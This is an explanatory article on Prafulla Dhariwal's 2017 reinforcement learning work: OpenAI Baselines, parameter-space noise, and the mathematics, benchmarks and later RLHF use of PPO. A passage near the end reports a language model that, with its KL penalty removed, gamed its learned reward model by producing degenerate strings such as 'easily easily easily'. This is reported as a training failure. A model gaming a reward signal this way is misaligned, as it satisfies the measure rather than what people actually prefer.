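# Prafulla Dhariwal's early reinforcement learning work: OpenAI Baselines and PPO

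## Prafulla Dhariwal's reinforcement learning work at OpenAI in 2017

Prafulla Dhariwal, an AI researcher from Pune, India, joined OpenAI while he was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2017 he co-authored three pieces of work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. One was OpenAI Baselines, a code library, and another was a paper on helping programs explore by adding random noise to a neural network's weights. He was also third of five authors on *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO became a default training method for game-playing programs and simulated robots, and later the standard way to train language models on human preferences.

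In *Team update* (2016), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman introduced Dhariwal as one of eight new team members. He described Dhariwal as an MIT undergraduate who was researching speech and vision and had won gold medals at the international olympiads in mathematics, physics and astronomy. According to the Free Press Journal's *Who Is Prafulla Dhariwal?*, he started as a research intern in May 2016 and graduated from MIT in 2017. Dhariwal's website lists three items under "Reinforcement Learning": the PPO paper, the noise paper and Baselines.

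### Policies, rewards and advantages

In reinforcement learning, at each step a program observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. In an Atari game, the state is the screen, the action is a joystick move, and the reward is the points scored. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, $\theta$, to increase the expected total reward. Researchers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

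Total reward is a poor guide to which actions deserve credit, since a high score may just reflect an easy starting position. Most methods therefore compare an action's expected result with the policy's average result from the same state. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected future reward if the policy acts from there on, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed as $a$. The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If the policy collects 10 points on average from some position, and 12 on average after a jump to the left, the jump has an advantage of 2. The true values are unknown, so programmers train a second network, called the critic or value function, to predict future reward, and use its predictions to estimate advantages.

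A policy gradient method runs the policy for a while, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and then moves the weights in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps in the batch, $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action at step $i$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\hat A_i$ the estimated advantage. This raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of actions with negative advantage.

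The formula holds only for data from the current policy, so the method is "on-policy" and the program must play again to collect new data after each update. Off-policy methods can learn from data from any policy, so they can store old experience and reuse it many times. A prominent example in 2017 was DeepMind's DQN, which learns $Q$ and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

In its July 2017 post on PPO, OpenAI identified step size as a weakness of policy gradient methods. Progress is very slow if the steps are too small, and performance can collapse if they are too large. A collapse does more harm than in ordinary supervised learning because the damaged policy then collects the next batch of data. Schulman and colleagues also found that making several updates from one batch with the plain objective often changed the policy destructively.

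### Trust Region Policy Optimization and its cost

PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), controls step size by limiting how far each update can move the policy. TRPO measures this distance with the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is the sum of $p \log(p/q)$ over all actions, and is zero when the two are identical. Moving from an even split between two actions to a 60/40 split gives a divergence of about 0.02, and moving from an even split to 90/10 gives about 0.51.

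Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from an exact identity. The expected reward of a new policy equals that of the old one plus the old policy's advantages, added up over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. The difficulty is that nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it has run. They therefore used a stand-in, or surrogate, $L$, which counts the states that the old policy visited. For very small changes the surrogate and the true reward move together, and for larger ones they proved a limit on the error:

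$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi,\tilde\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\eta$ is expected discounted reward, $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the old and new policies, $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage, and the divergence is measured in the state where the two policies differ most. If the advantages are exact, maximizing the right-hand side at every update never makes the policy worse.

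As a working rule this is far too cautious. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1. Then $C$ is 39,600, and a divergence of only 0.01 in a single state costs 396, while the most the surrogate could promise is a gain of 100. TRPO drops the penalty and sets a limit $\delta$ on the divergence averaged over states:

$$\max_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(\theta)\,\hat A_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}_i(\theta) \le \delta.$$

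Here $\mathrm{KL}_i(\theta)$ is the divergence between the old and new policies in state $s_i$, and the probability ratio $r_i(\theta)$ is the new policy's probability of the sampled action $a_i$ divided by the old policy's. The proof does not cover this version, which uses the average divergence where the theorem requires the maximum. TRPO still tended to improve steadily with little tuning in Schulman and colleagues' experiments on Atari games and simulated swimming, hopping and walking.

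Enforcing the KL limit takes extra computation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the steps. The program approximates the KL limit by a quadratic function of the change in weights, whose coefficients form the Fisher matrix $\mathbf{F}$. This matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. To avoid building it, the program finds the direction $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{F}^{-1}\mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is the ordinary gradient, by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with a vector. It begins with a step of length $\sqrt{2\delta / \mathbf{v}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{F}\mathbf{v}}$ along that direction and shortens the step until the policy is within the actual limit.

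Besides being complicated, TRPO does not work with some common network designs. Schulman and colleagues named dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, and designs in which the policy and the critic share weights. Sharing weights is useful in Atari games, where both have to interpret the same screen. Schulman and colleagues wanted PPO to be as reliable as TRPO while using ordinary gradient steps.

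### OpenAI Baselines

Researchers justify new methods like these by showing that they beat older ones in experiments, but in 2017 such comparisons were unreliable. Scores varied a lot from run to run, papers left out necessary tricks, and a coding error could lower a score without causing a crash. A new algorithm might therefore appear better than an older one only because the researcher's copy of the older one was faulty. To rule this out, OpenAI launched Baselines on 24 May 2017, releasing implementations that it had checked against published results (OpenAI, 2017).

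In the launch post, OpenAI reported on a sample of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms. Six had subtle bugs that a community member had found and the code's author had confirmed. Some bugs were mild, such as ignoring the gradient on some examples, but the serious ones made reported scores higher than the true result. OpenAI did not state how it chose the ten, so the sample cannot show how common bugs were across the field, but it does show that popular implementations could contain them.

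OpenAI's own code had also failed without producing an error. DQN implementations usually convert the game screen to greyscale to save computation. When OpenAI's DQN did badly at Seaquest, a submarine game, the team looked at the converted images and found no fish in them. They had set the coefficients for green wrongly, which made the fish blend into the background. OpenAI then added a function to Gym, its collection of test environments, that lets a researcher play a game from the same images the program receives.

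Another bug came from ambiguous wording in DeepMind's DQN paper, which recommends clipping "the error term" to between −1 and 1. A programmer can read this as clipping the objective itself, as at least one public implementation did. The gradient of a clipped objective is zero wherever the error is large, so the network learns nothing from its largest errors. The correct reading is to clip the error where it enters the gradient. OpenAI also advised fixing bugs before tuning settings, since a researcher may otherwise choose settings that merely compensate for a bug.

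The first release contained DQN and three of its variants. PPO and TRPO followed in July; their first public code dates to 20 July 2017, according to a draft guide to PPO's implementation on the ICLR Blog Track. In an update to its July post, OpenAI added PPO2, a GPU version of PPO that ran about three times as fast on Atari as the existing one, and ACER, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. A separate release added A2C and ACKTR. According to OpenAI, an ACKTR update took only 10–25% more computation than an ordinary gradient step, while TRPO's conjugate gradient method took more computation than ACKTR.

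OpenAI's *Baselines* library drew a large audience, with about 16,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub by May 2025, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. By then OpenAI had long since put it into maintenance, planning only bug fixes and minor updates. The notes to a later version of *Baselines* list the original PPO code as an "obsolete version", replaced by PPO2. Revisions to the code also changed the scores it produced, which complicates later attempts to reproduce PPO's results.

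### Noise in the weights

A reinforcement learning program that always takes the action it currently rates best may never discover a better one, so it needs some source of variety. In 2017 this was usually noise in the actions, such as an occasional random move or a small random push added to each motor command. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, instead added noise to the policy's weights, drawing one random perturbation at the start of each episode (one run of the game or task) and keeping it until the end. Whereas noisy actions make a simulated robot respond differently each time it meets the same state, noisy weights keep its response the same throughout an episode, so it tries out one consistent variation on its usual behavior.

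Choosing the amount of noise is difficult because the same disturbance can be harmless in one layer and ruinous in another, and this sensitivity changes during training. The team used layer normalization, a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs, to make the layers similarly sensitive to noise. To set the overall scale $\sigma$, they measured how much the perturbed policy's actions differed from the unperturbed policy's. If the difference was at or below a chosen threshold, they multiplied $\sigma$ by a fixed factor, and otherwise they divided $\sigma$ by the same factor. This lets the researcher set the noise by its effect on behaviour, which is far easier to judge than a change in weights.

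In OpenAI's *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), a policy trained with parameter noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, scores around 3,000 after 20 episodes, against around 1,500 with action noise. Plappert and colleagues attributed the gap to what the runners learned. Runners trained with other kinds of exploration settled on flipping over and wriggling forward on their backs, while those trained with parameter noise started the same but soon found a better way to move.

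Parameter noise outperformed the alternatives on HalfCheetah, but only did about as well as them on most of the other continuous control tasks. The underlying algorithm often learned good policies on those tasks without any noise, so they were poor tests of exploration. Across 21 Atari games, with three runs per configuration, parameter noise often beat action noise, particularly in Enduro and Freeway, where consistent behaviour helps. It did not solve Montezuma's Revenge, which rarely gives any reward.

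The project also ran into the kind of problem Baselines was meant to prevent. In early experiments with DQN, the perturbations sometimes made the program repeat one action endlessly, so the team added an output layer to represent the policy. While preparing the code for release, they tried leaving that layer out, and the simpler version worked about as well. OpenAI thought this was probably because the team had since changed how it rescaled the noise.

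### Dhariwal's share of the work

Dhariwal's own share of this work is hard to establish. Machine learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first, which suggests John Schulman for PPO and Matthias Plappert for parameter noise. Plappert is also the contact author of the noise paper, where Dhariwal is third of nine authors. Dhariwal is third of five on the PPO paper but fourth in OpenAI's blog post on PPO, so his exact position is weak evidence of how much he contributed. The PPO paper does not list individual contributions. On his website, Dhariwal uses asterisks, which customarily mark equal contribution, beside names on many of his other papers, but not on any of the three reinforcement learning items.

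The recommended citation for Baselines lists Dhariwal first, but its ten names are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't make Baselines an exception. The nine names in an earlier version of the citation were also in alphabetical order (Dhariwal, Hesse and colleagues, 2017, *OpenAI Baselines*).

The code's public history does not show how much Dhariwal contributed either. Schulman is the recorded author of *ppo and trpo*, the commit that first made the PPO and TRPO code public, which changed 31 files and added 2,191 lines. Baselines had begun as an internal project, so a commit under one name could include colleagues' code. Ecosyste.ms counts 294 commits by 120 people but does not break them down by person. Dhariwal's name does not appear among those shown in a MorphLLM log for April 2019 to January 2020, but by then he had moved to other work. The evidence supports calling him a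 co-author of PPO and Baselines, but not the inventor of PPO or the leader of Baselines.

Dhariwal's other work was in generative modelling, which trains networks to produce images, sound or text. He had already co-authored a 2017 conference paper in that field, on variational autoencoders. In 2018 he and Durk Kingma published the image model Glow as equal contributors, and he later worked on the music generator Jukebox, the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2. By 2024 he led the OpenAI team behind GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4o would not have happened without Dhariwal, the Free Press Journal reported.

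## How PPO works and how it fared in benchmark experiments

PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and taking many small gradient steps on it. In the 2017 paper's main robot experiments, each round went like this:

1. The current policy acts for 2,048 steps. The program stores each state, action and reward, and the probability the policy gave to the action it took.
2. With the critic's help, the program estimates an advantage for each of the 2,048 actions.
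3. The program shuffles the steps, splits them into 32 minibatches of 64, and takes one gradient step on each. It goes through the whole batch ten times, which makes 320 gradient steps.
4. It discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

PPO's usual way of estimating advantages is generalized advantage estimation, a 2015 method. It starts from the critic's error at each step,

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

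where $R_t$ is the reward. A positive error means that the step turned out better than the critic had predicted. The advantage estimate adds up this error and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the paper's settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an error ten steps later counts about 54% as much as an immediate one. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the estimates less noisy but more dependent on a critic that may be wrong.

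### The clipped objective

After the first gradient step, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. The probability ratio $r_i(\theta)$ measures how far it has moved on each sampled action, and PPO maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\Big(r_i(\theta)\,\hat A_i,\;\; \text{clip}\big(r_i(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat A_i\Big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest endpoint (in TRPO's bound, $\epsilon$ stood for the largest advantage). With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

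Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.25 and the new one gives it 0.35, so the ratio is 1.4. If the advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.4 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability further would not change the minimum, so the gradient of this term is zero. If the advantage is −1, the two terms are −1.4 and −1.2, so the minimum is −1.4. This value still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. This matters because an update driven by other samples can make a bad action more likely. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.15, a ratio of 0.6, the gradient is zero when the advantage is −1 but not when it is +1.

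Clipping removes the incentive to leave the range, but it doesn't keep the policy inside. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping, because all ratios equal 1 at the start of a round. If that step is large, a ratio can land well outside the range before clipping has any effect. When they trained a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios were consistently beyond the limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) that extra passes over the data could help even with $\epsilon$ set to zero. They thought the likely cause was momentum in Adam, the standard optimizer, which keeps changing the weights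 after the gradient has vanished.

The full objective also trains the critic and rewards variety in the policy's actions:

$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - \frac{c_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(V_\theta(s_i) - V_i^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + \frac{c_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_i)\big].$$

The target $V_i^{\text{targ}}$ is the critic's earlier prediction plus the estimated advantage. $H$ is the policy's entropy, which for a fixed set of actions is highest when all of them are equally likely, so this term discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. On Atari, where the policy and critic shared a network, Schulman and colleagues set $c_1$ to 1 and $c_2$ to 0.01. For the main robot tasks, they used separate networks and no entropy term.

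The paper also tested a variant that drops clipping and instead subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from the objective. After each round, the program halves $\beta$ if the divergence was less than two-thirds of a chosen target and doubles it if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target.

### The 2017 experiments

Schulman and colleagues first compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robot tasks. They trained every version three times on each task, for one million steps per run, changing only the random seed between runs. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1, then averaged each version's scores over its 21 runs.

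| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ratio clipped to 0.8–1.2 ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | 0.82 |
| Ratio clipped to 0.9–1.1 ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 0.76 |
| KL penalty that adapts, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| KL penalty that stays fixed, best of four coefficients | 0.72 |
| Ratio clipped to 0.7–1.3 ($\epsilon = 0.3$) | 0.70 |
| No limit | −0.39 |

Scores were much higher with some limit than without one. The score without a limit is negative because on HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, training left the policy far worse than random. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is much weaker. Clipping's 0.08 lead over the best penalty is smaller than the 0.12 gap between two of the clipping ranges, and with three seeds per task, some of that lead may be chance.

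The researchers then compared PPO, using the best-performing clipping range of 0.2, with TRPO, A2C and other methods on the same seven tasks. PPO did best on almost all of them, but it had some advantage because they had chosen its clipping range on this benchmark.

Dhariwal and his coauthors compared PPO with A2C and ACER, whose settings they had tuned for Atari, on 49 Atari games for 10 million steps per game. By average reward over the whole of training, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie, according to the paper's revised version of August 2017. So PPO tended to learn faster, but ACER more often finished with a higher score. Some of the margins were very large. PPO's final score on Kangaroo was 9,929 against 50 for ACER, while on Gopher ACER scored 37,802 against 2,933 for PPO.

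The abstract says PPO outperforms "other online policy gradient methods". This is fair for A2C, since PPO beat it on final score in 40 of the 49 games. Against ACER, the claim holds only for speed of learning, though "online" may be meant to exclude methods like ACER that replay stored experience. The abstract also says PPO balances simplicity, data efficiency and running time well. The algorithm is plainly simple, but the paper's graphs plot reward against steps of experience, so they don't test the claim about running time.

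### Clipping or code details?

Engstrom and colleagues asked how much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from clipping. They found nine features in the Baselines code that the TRPO code lacked and the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the Baselines code rescaled rewards by a running estimate of their spread, normalized the robot's sensor readings, started the networks from specially scaled weights, and lowered the learning rate during training. None of these features depends on clipping, so a programmer could add most of them to TRPO.

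The team built PPO and TRPO with and without such details. They also built a version of PPO that kept the details but dropped clipping. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
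| PPO with details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Full PPO beats plain TRPO on all three tasks, but most of that lead disappears when both algorithms have the implementation details or both lack them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details does much better than full PPO. The share of the lead that comes from the details depends on whether they are added to TRPO or removed from PPO. On Walker2d, adding them to TRPO closes about half of the gap, while removing them from PPO more than eliminates it. By either measure, the details account for at least half of PPO's lead on every task.

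The result for PPO without clipping is harder to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that clipping is not necessary for high performance. The confidence intervals for the two versions overlap on Hopper and Humanoid, but not on Walker2d, where PPO with clipping scored 15% higher. The team also tuned each version separately, and chose policy learning rates five to seven and a half times smaller for the version without clipping than for standard PPO. A smaller learning rate also keeps updates small, which would help explain why removing clipping did little harm here but was disastrous in 2017, when Schulman and colleagues removed it and kept the same learning rate.

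An image-generation experiment fits this reading. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO with and without clipping, using the same training configuration on tasks testing colour, shape and texture. Without clipping, rewards rose at first but then became less stable and ended lower than with clipping on all three tasks.

Engstrom and colleagues examined the code of PPO2, which OpenAI added to Baselines in November 2017, four months after the PPO paper. Their result therefore applies most directly to PPO as researchers came to use it, and it is less certain how much the implementation details contributed to the scores in the original paper.

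A much larger study at Google had more favourable results for PPO's objective. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 design choices in a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. They varied related choices together at random, ran three seeds per combination, and compared options by how well the best 5% of combinations with each one performed. PPO's objective was the best they compared on four of the five tasks and close to the best on HalfCheetah. When they also picked the best setting for each of the other objectives, PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks. Neither task was in the original PPO comparison, so the default settings had not been fitted to them.

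This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because TRPO was not among the methods compared. The plain policy gradient did badly on every task, probably because it can't handle repeated passes over the same data. Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that keeping the new policy close to the old one is crucial. However, they started from settings close to PPO2's defaults, which may have suited PPO's objective better than the others.

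They also found that small choices could greatly affect performance. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. With smaller weights, the robot begins with small movements that hardly depend on what it senses. Papers rarely mention this choice. Clipping the critic's updates, another feature of the Baselines code, made results worse at every threshold they tried. For the policy's clipping range, they advised starting at 0.25 and trying higher and lower values.

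*PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) later compared clipping with a penalty, and the results were again close. On robot tasks, standard PPO had a normalized reward of 5.4, against 4.4 for a version that penalizes a different measure of distance between policies. On Atari, the scores were 5.8 and 5.6, and the two methods won the same number of games.

### Reproducing the scores

PPO's benchmark scores vary with the version of the code, so anyone checking them has to choose which version to run. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, an ICLR Blog Track guide, traced the changes to the Baselines code and the scores for each version. On the Atari game Breakout, the original PPO paper reported 274.8 points. OpenAI's October 2018 benchmark of PPO2 gave 114.3, and the last public version, dated January 2020, scored 409.3 in the guide's tests. The corresponding BeamRider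 scores were 1,590, 1,299 and 2,628.

The guide lists 13 details that apply to all tasks, nine for Atari, nine for robot control, five for networks with memory and one for actions with several parts. Some are very obscure. For example, the code sets a small constant in the Adam optimizer to a value that the paper doesn't mention and the user can't configure. By default, it also runs as many copies of an Atari game in parallel as the computer has processors, so the same command can train differently on two machines. The guide includes a version of PPO rewritten from scratch with these details, and its scores closely matched those of the original code. The guide does not test which details matter, and it warns that findings from robot tasks may not carry over to Atari.

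Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran that kind of check on a large scale. They used the same settings for PPO from five popular libraries and trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games. Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou. Hundal and colleagues suspected serious bugs in the two weaker libraries but focused on explaining differences among the stronger three. Tianshou's low scores seem inconsistent with its own benchmark, which the ICLR Blog Track guide lists at about 400 points on Breakout, so another possible explanation is an interaction between the library and the imposed settings.

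Even the three good libraries differed significantly on nine games. Chance would produce about three such differences in 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold, but several of these were far too large to be chance. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points and the other two under 950,000, because Baselines let a single game run longer. When the team imposed the same limit of 108,000 frames, the Baselines average fell to 848,000. The change removed the significant differences in three of the nine games, and the other six remained unexplained.

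A benchmark score thus reflects the code, settings and test environment together. Researchers can use it to choose code and settings for similar tasks. To attribute the result to one part, such as clipping, they have to change only that part and then retune the rest, but few comparisons include both steps.

### Seeds and length of training

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much the result of a single run depends on chance. They trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for 10 million steps per run. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed while the rest learned. At that failure rate, there is about a one-in-three chance that three runs with different seeds will include no failures. On another task, in which a robot must stand up, scores ranged from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

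They also compared PPO with three more recent algorithms on 48 of the tasks. PPO's median score averaged 29% of the maximum. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method, reached 26% with a tenth as much experience as PPO. TD-MPC, which learns to predict how its environment will respond, reached 40% with a twentieth as much. PPO's results also varied the most. On the 21 tasks where all four algorithms made reasonable progress, the gap between a very good and a very bad run (the 95th and 5th percentiles) averaged 29% of the scale for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC. Normalizing the outputs of the network's layers made PPO's results vary less.

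Judging by this evidence, PPO is a poor choice when experience is scarce, as it is on a physical robot. Tanaka and Mahmood ran one copy of each task at a time to mimic that situation. In simulation, where experience is easy to collect, programmers usually run PPO on many copies at once.

Beukman and colleagues studied that opposite case, in which PPO often stops improving long before it reaches the best possible score. They treated each round of PPO as one large, noisy step. If the step is too large for the amount of data behind it, the policy jumps around a good solution without settling. In their tests, a wide clipping range led to early plateaus and a narrow one slowed learning. When they tightened the limit on a policy that had stalled, it began to improve again, so the network had not lost its ability to learn.

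Collecting more data per round also helped. In Kinetix, a varied set of two-dimensional physics puzzles, standard configurations stopped improving within ten billion steps. With more than a million copies of the environment running in parallel, PPO kept improving up to a trillion steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that adding copies lowered scores on some tasks, but in their setup this also shortened the stretch of experience collected from each copy. Beukman and colleagues kept the stretches and gradient settings the same and took more gradient steps per round. They also found that the best step size shrinks as the training budget grows. A clipping range that looks best after one million steps, as 0.2 did in 2017, may therefore be too wide for a much longer run.

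## PPO in use, from games and robots to human feedback

Schulman and colleagues submitted the PPO paper on 20 July 2017. OpenAI wrote in its post on PPO that month that the algorithm had already become its default for reinforcement learning "because of its ease of use and good performance".

DeepMind had also adopted PPO. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, published the same month, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses. For PPO, the paper cites a 2016 conference tutorial by Pieter Abbeel and John Schulman and code that Schulman published that year. This version limited each update with an adaptive KL penalty instead of clipping. OpenAI's post also describes the KL version as the older one. The basic method therefore predates the paper Dhariwal co-wrote, whose new algorithm was the clipped version.

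Heess and colleagues ran many copies of the program in parallel and averaged their gradients. They rewarded the bodies mainly for moving forward and generated a new course for every episode. A two-legged walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although the reward had no term for either. On three simpler tasks, their distributed PPO scored about as well as TRPO and took less time. Results for the humanoid varied a lot between seeds, as PPO's results did in Tanaka and Mahmood's later tests.

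Five weeks after the PPO paper, Google Brain researchers released their own implementation, *TensorFlow Agents* (Hafner, Davidson and Vanhoucke, 2017), which also used the KL penalty. They found that the penalty worked very well and did not try clipping. So some of PPO's first users outside OpenAI did not use clipping, the feature it later became known for, which is consistent with the small difference between the two versions in benchmark tests. OpenAI's later teaching code limited updates using both clipping and KL divergence. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* documentation, the program clips at 0.2 and takes up to 80 gradient steps on each batch, but stops early if the estimated KL divergence grows too large.

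OpenAI then scaled PPO up for Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five. Its program, OpenAI Five, trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. On 13 April 2019, the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It also beat 99.4% of human players in a public online event. OpenAI Five was a single training run, with no matching run by another algorithm, so nobody can tell how much of its success was due to PPO rather than the amount of computation.

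OpenAI also used PPO to train the policy in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). PPO's main weakness on robots is that it needs a lot of experience. Training the policy in simulation before it controlled the physical hand avoided this problem. PPO also remained in use outside language models, as in the 2025 image-generation and 2026 physics-puzzle experiments described earlier.

### How PPO trains a language model

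In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is a language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response.

A language model has no game score to maximize, so researchers build a reward model. They ask people to compare responses to the same prompt, then train a network to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. With pairs of responses, the usual assumption is that

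$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(x,y_1) - \text{score}(x,y_2))}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers can choose the zero point freely.

PPO does not maximize the score alone. The reward for a response also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

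$$R(x,y) = \text{score}(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Suppose a response scores 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the trained model gives the response a log-probability 5 higher than the starting model does, which makes the trained model about 148 times as likely to write it. The reward is $2.0 - 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$. If the gap were 12, the reward would be 0.8. If the trained model were less likely than the starting model to write the response, the penalty would become a bonus. The average log-probability gap over the trained model's own responses is the KL divergence between the two models, so the term is called a KL penalty.

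The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-probability gap is a sum of one term per token. The program penalizes each token by its own term and adds the score at the last token. PPO then uses a critic to estimate an advantage for every token and updates the model with the clipped objective, as it would for a game.

### Two limits on change

Clipping and the KL penalty both discourage the model from changing. Clipping measures change from the policy that generated the current batch, so the reference is updated with each new batch, while the KL penalty always measures change from the starting model.

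Clipping alone therefore cannot stop a slow drift. Suppose each of 100 successive batches raises a token's probability by 1%. Every probability ratio is about 1.01, well within the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping never has any effect. By the end, the token is 2.7 times as likely as at the start, and the KL penalty has grown with it. The original PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, as a substitute for clipping. That penalty measured change from the policy that had collected the batch, so it would not stop a slow drift either.

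Drift matters because the reward model was trained on a limited set of responses. If the language model's text becomes very different from those responses, its scores from the reward model may no longer match what people would prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed this effect in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. When they removed the penalty while training a model to write positive text, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

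### From video clips to GPT-2

RLHF predates PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which came out the month before the PPO paper, used A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers could train new behaviors that are hard to write a reward for by hand, such as a backflip. They preferred policy gradient methods because the reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in, but they wrote that any algorithm suited to the task could be used.

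Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). Dhariwal was not an author, but the team used code from Baselines, the library he had co-written, citing it as "the PPO2 version of Proximal Policy Optimization from Dhariwal et al. (2017)". This is the most direct documented link between Baselines and the training of language models. Hafner and colleagues had cited the library earlier, in August 2017, but they credited Szymon Sidor, Schulman, Matthias Plappert "and contributors" without naming Dhariwal.

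The first tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. The model wrote 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024, and PPO took four gradient steps on each batch, or about 7,800 in all. During training, the program raised $\beta$ when the KL divergence was above its target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at a time.

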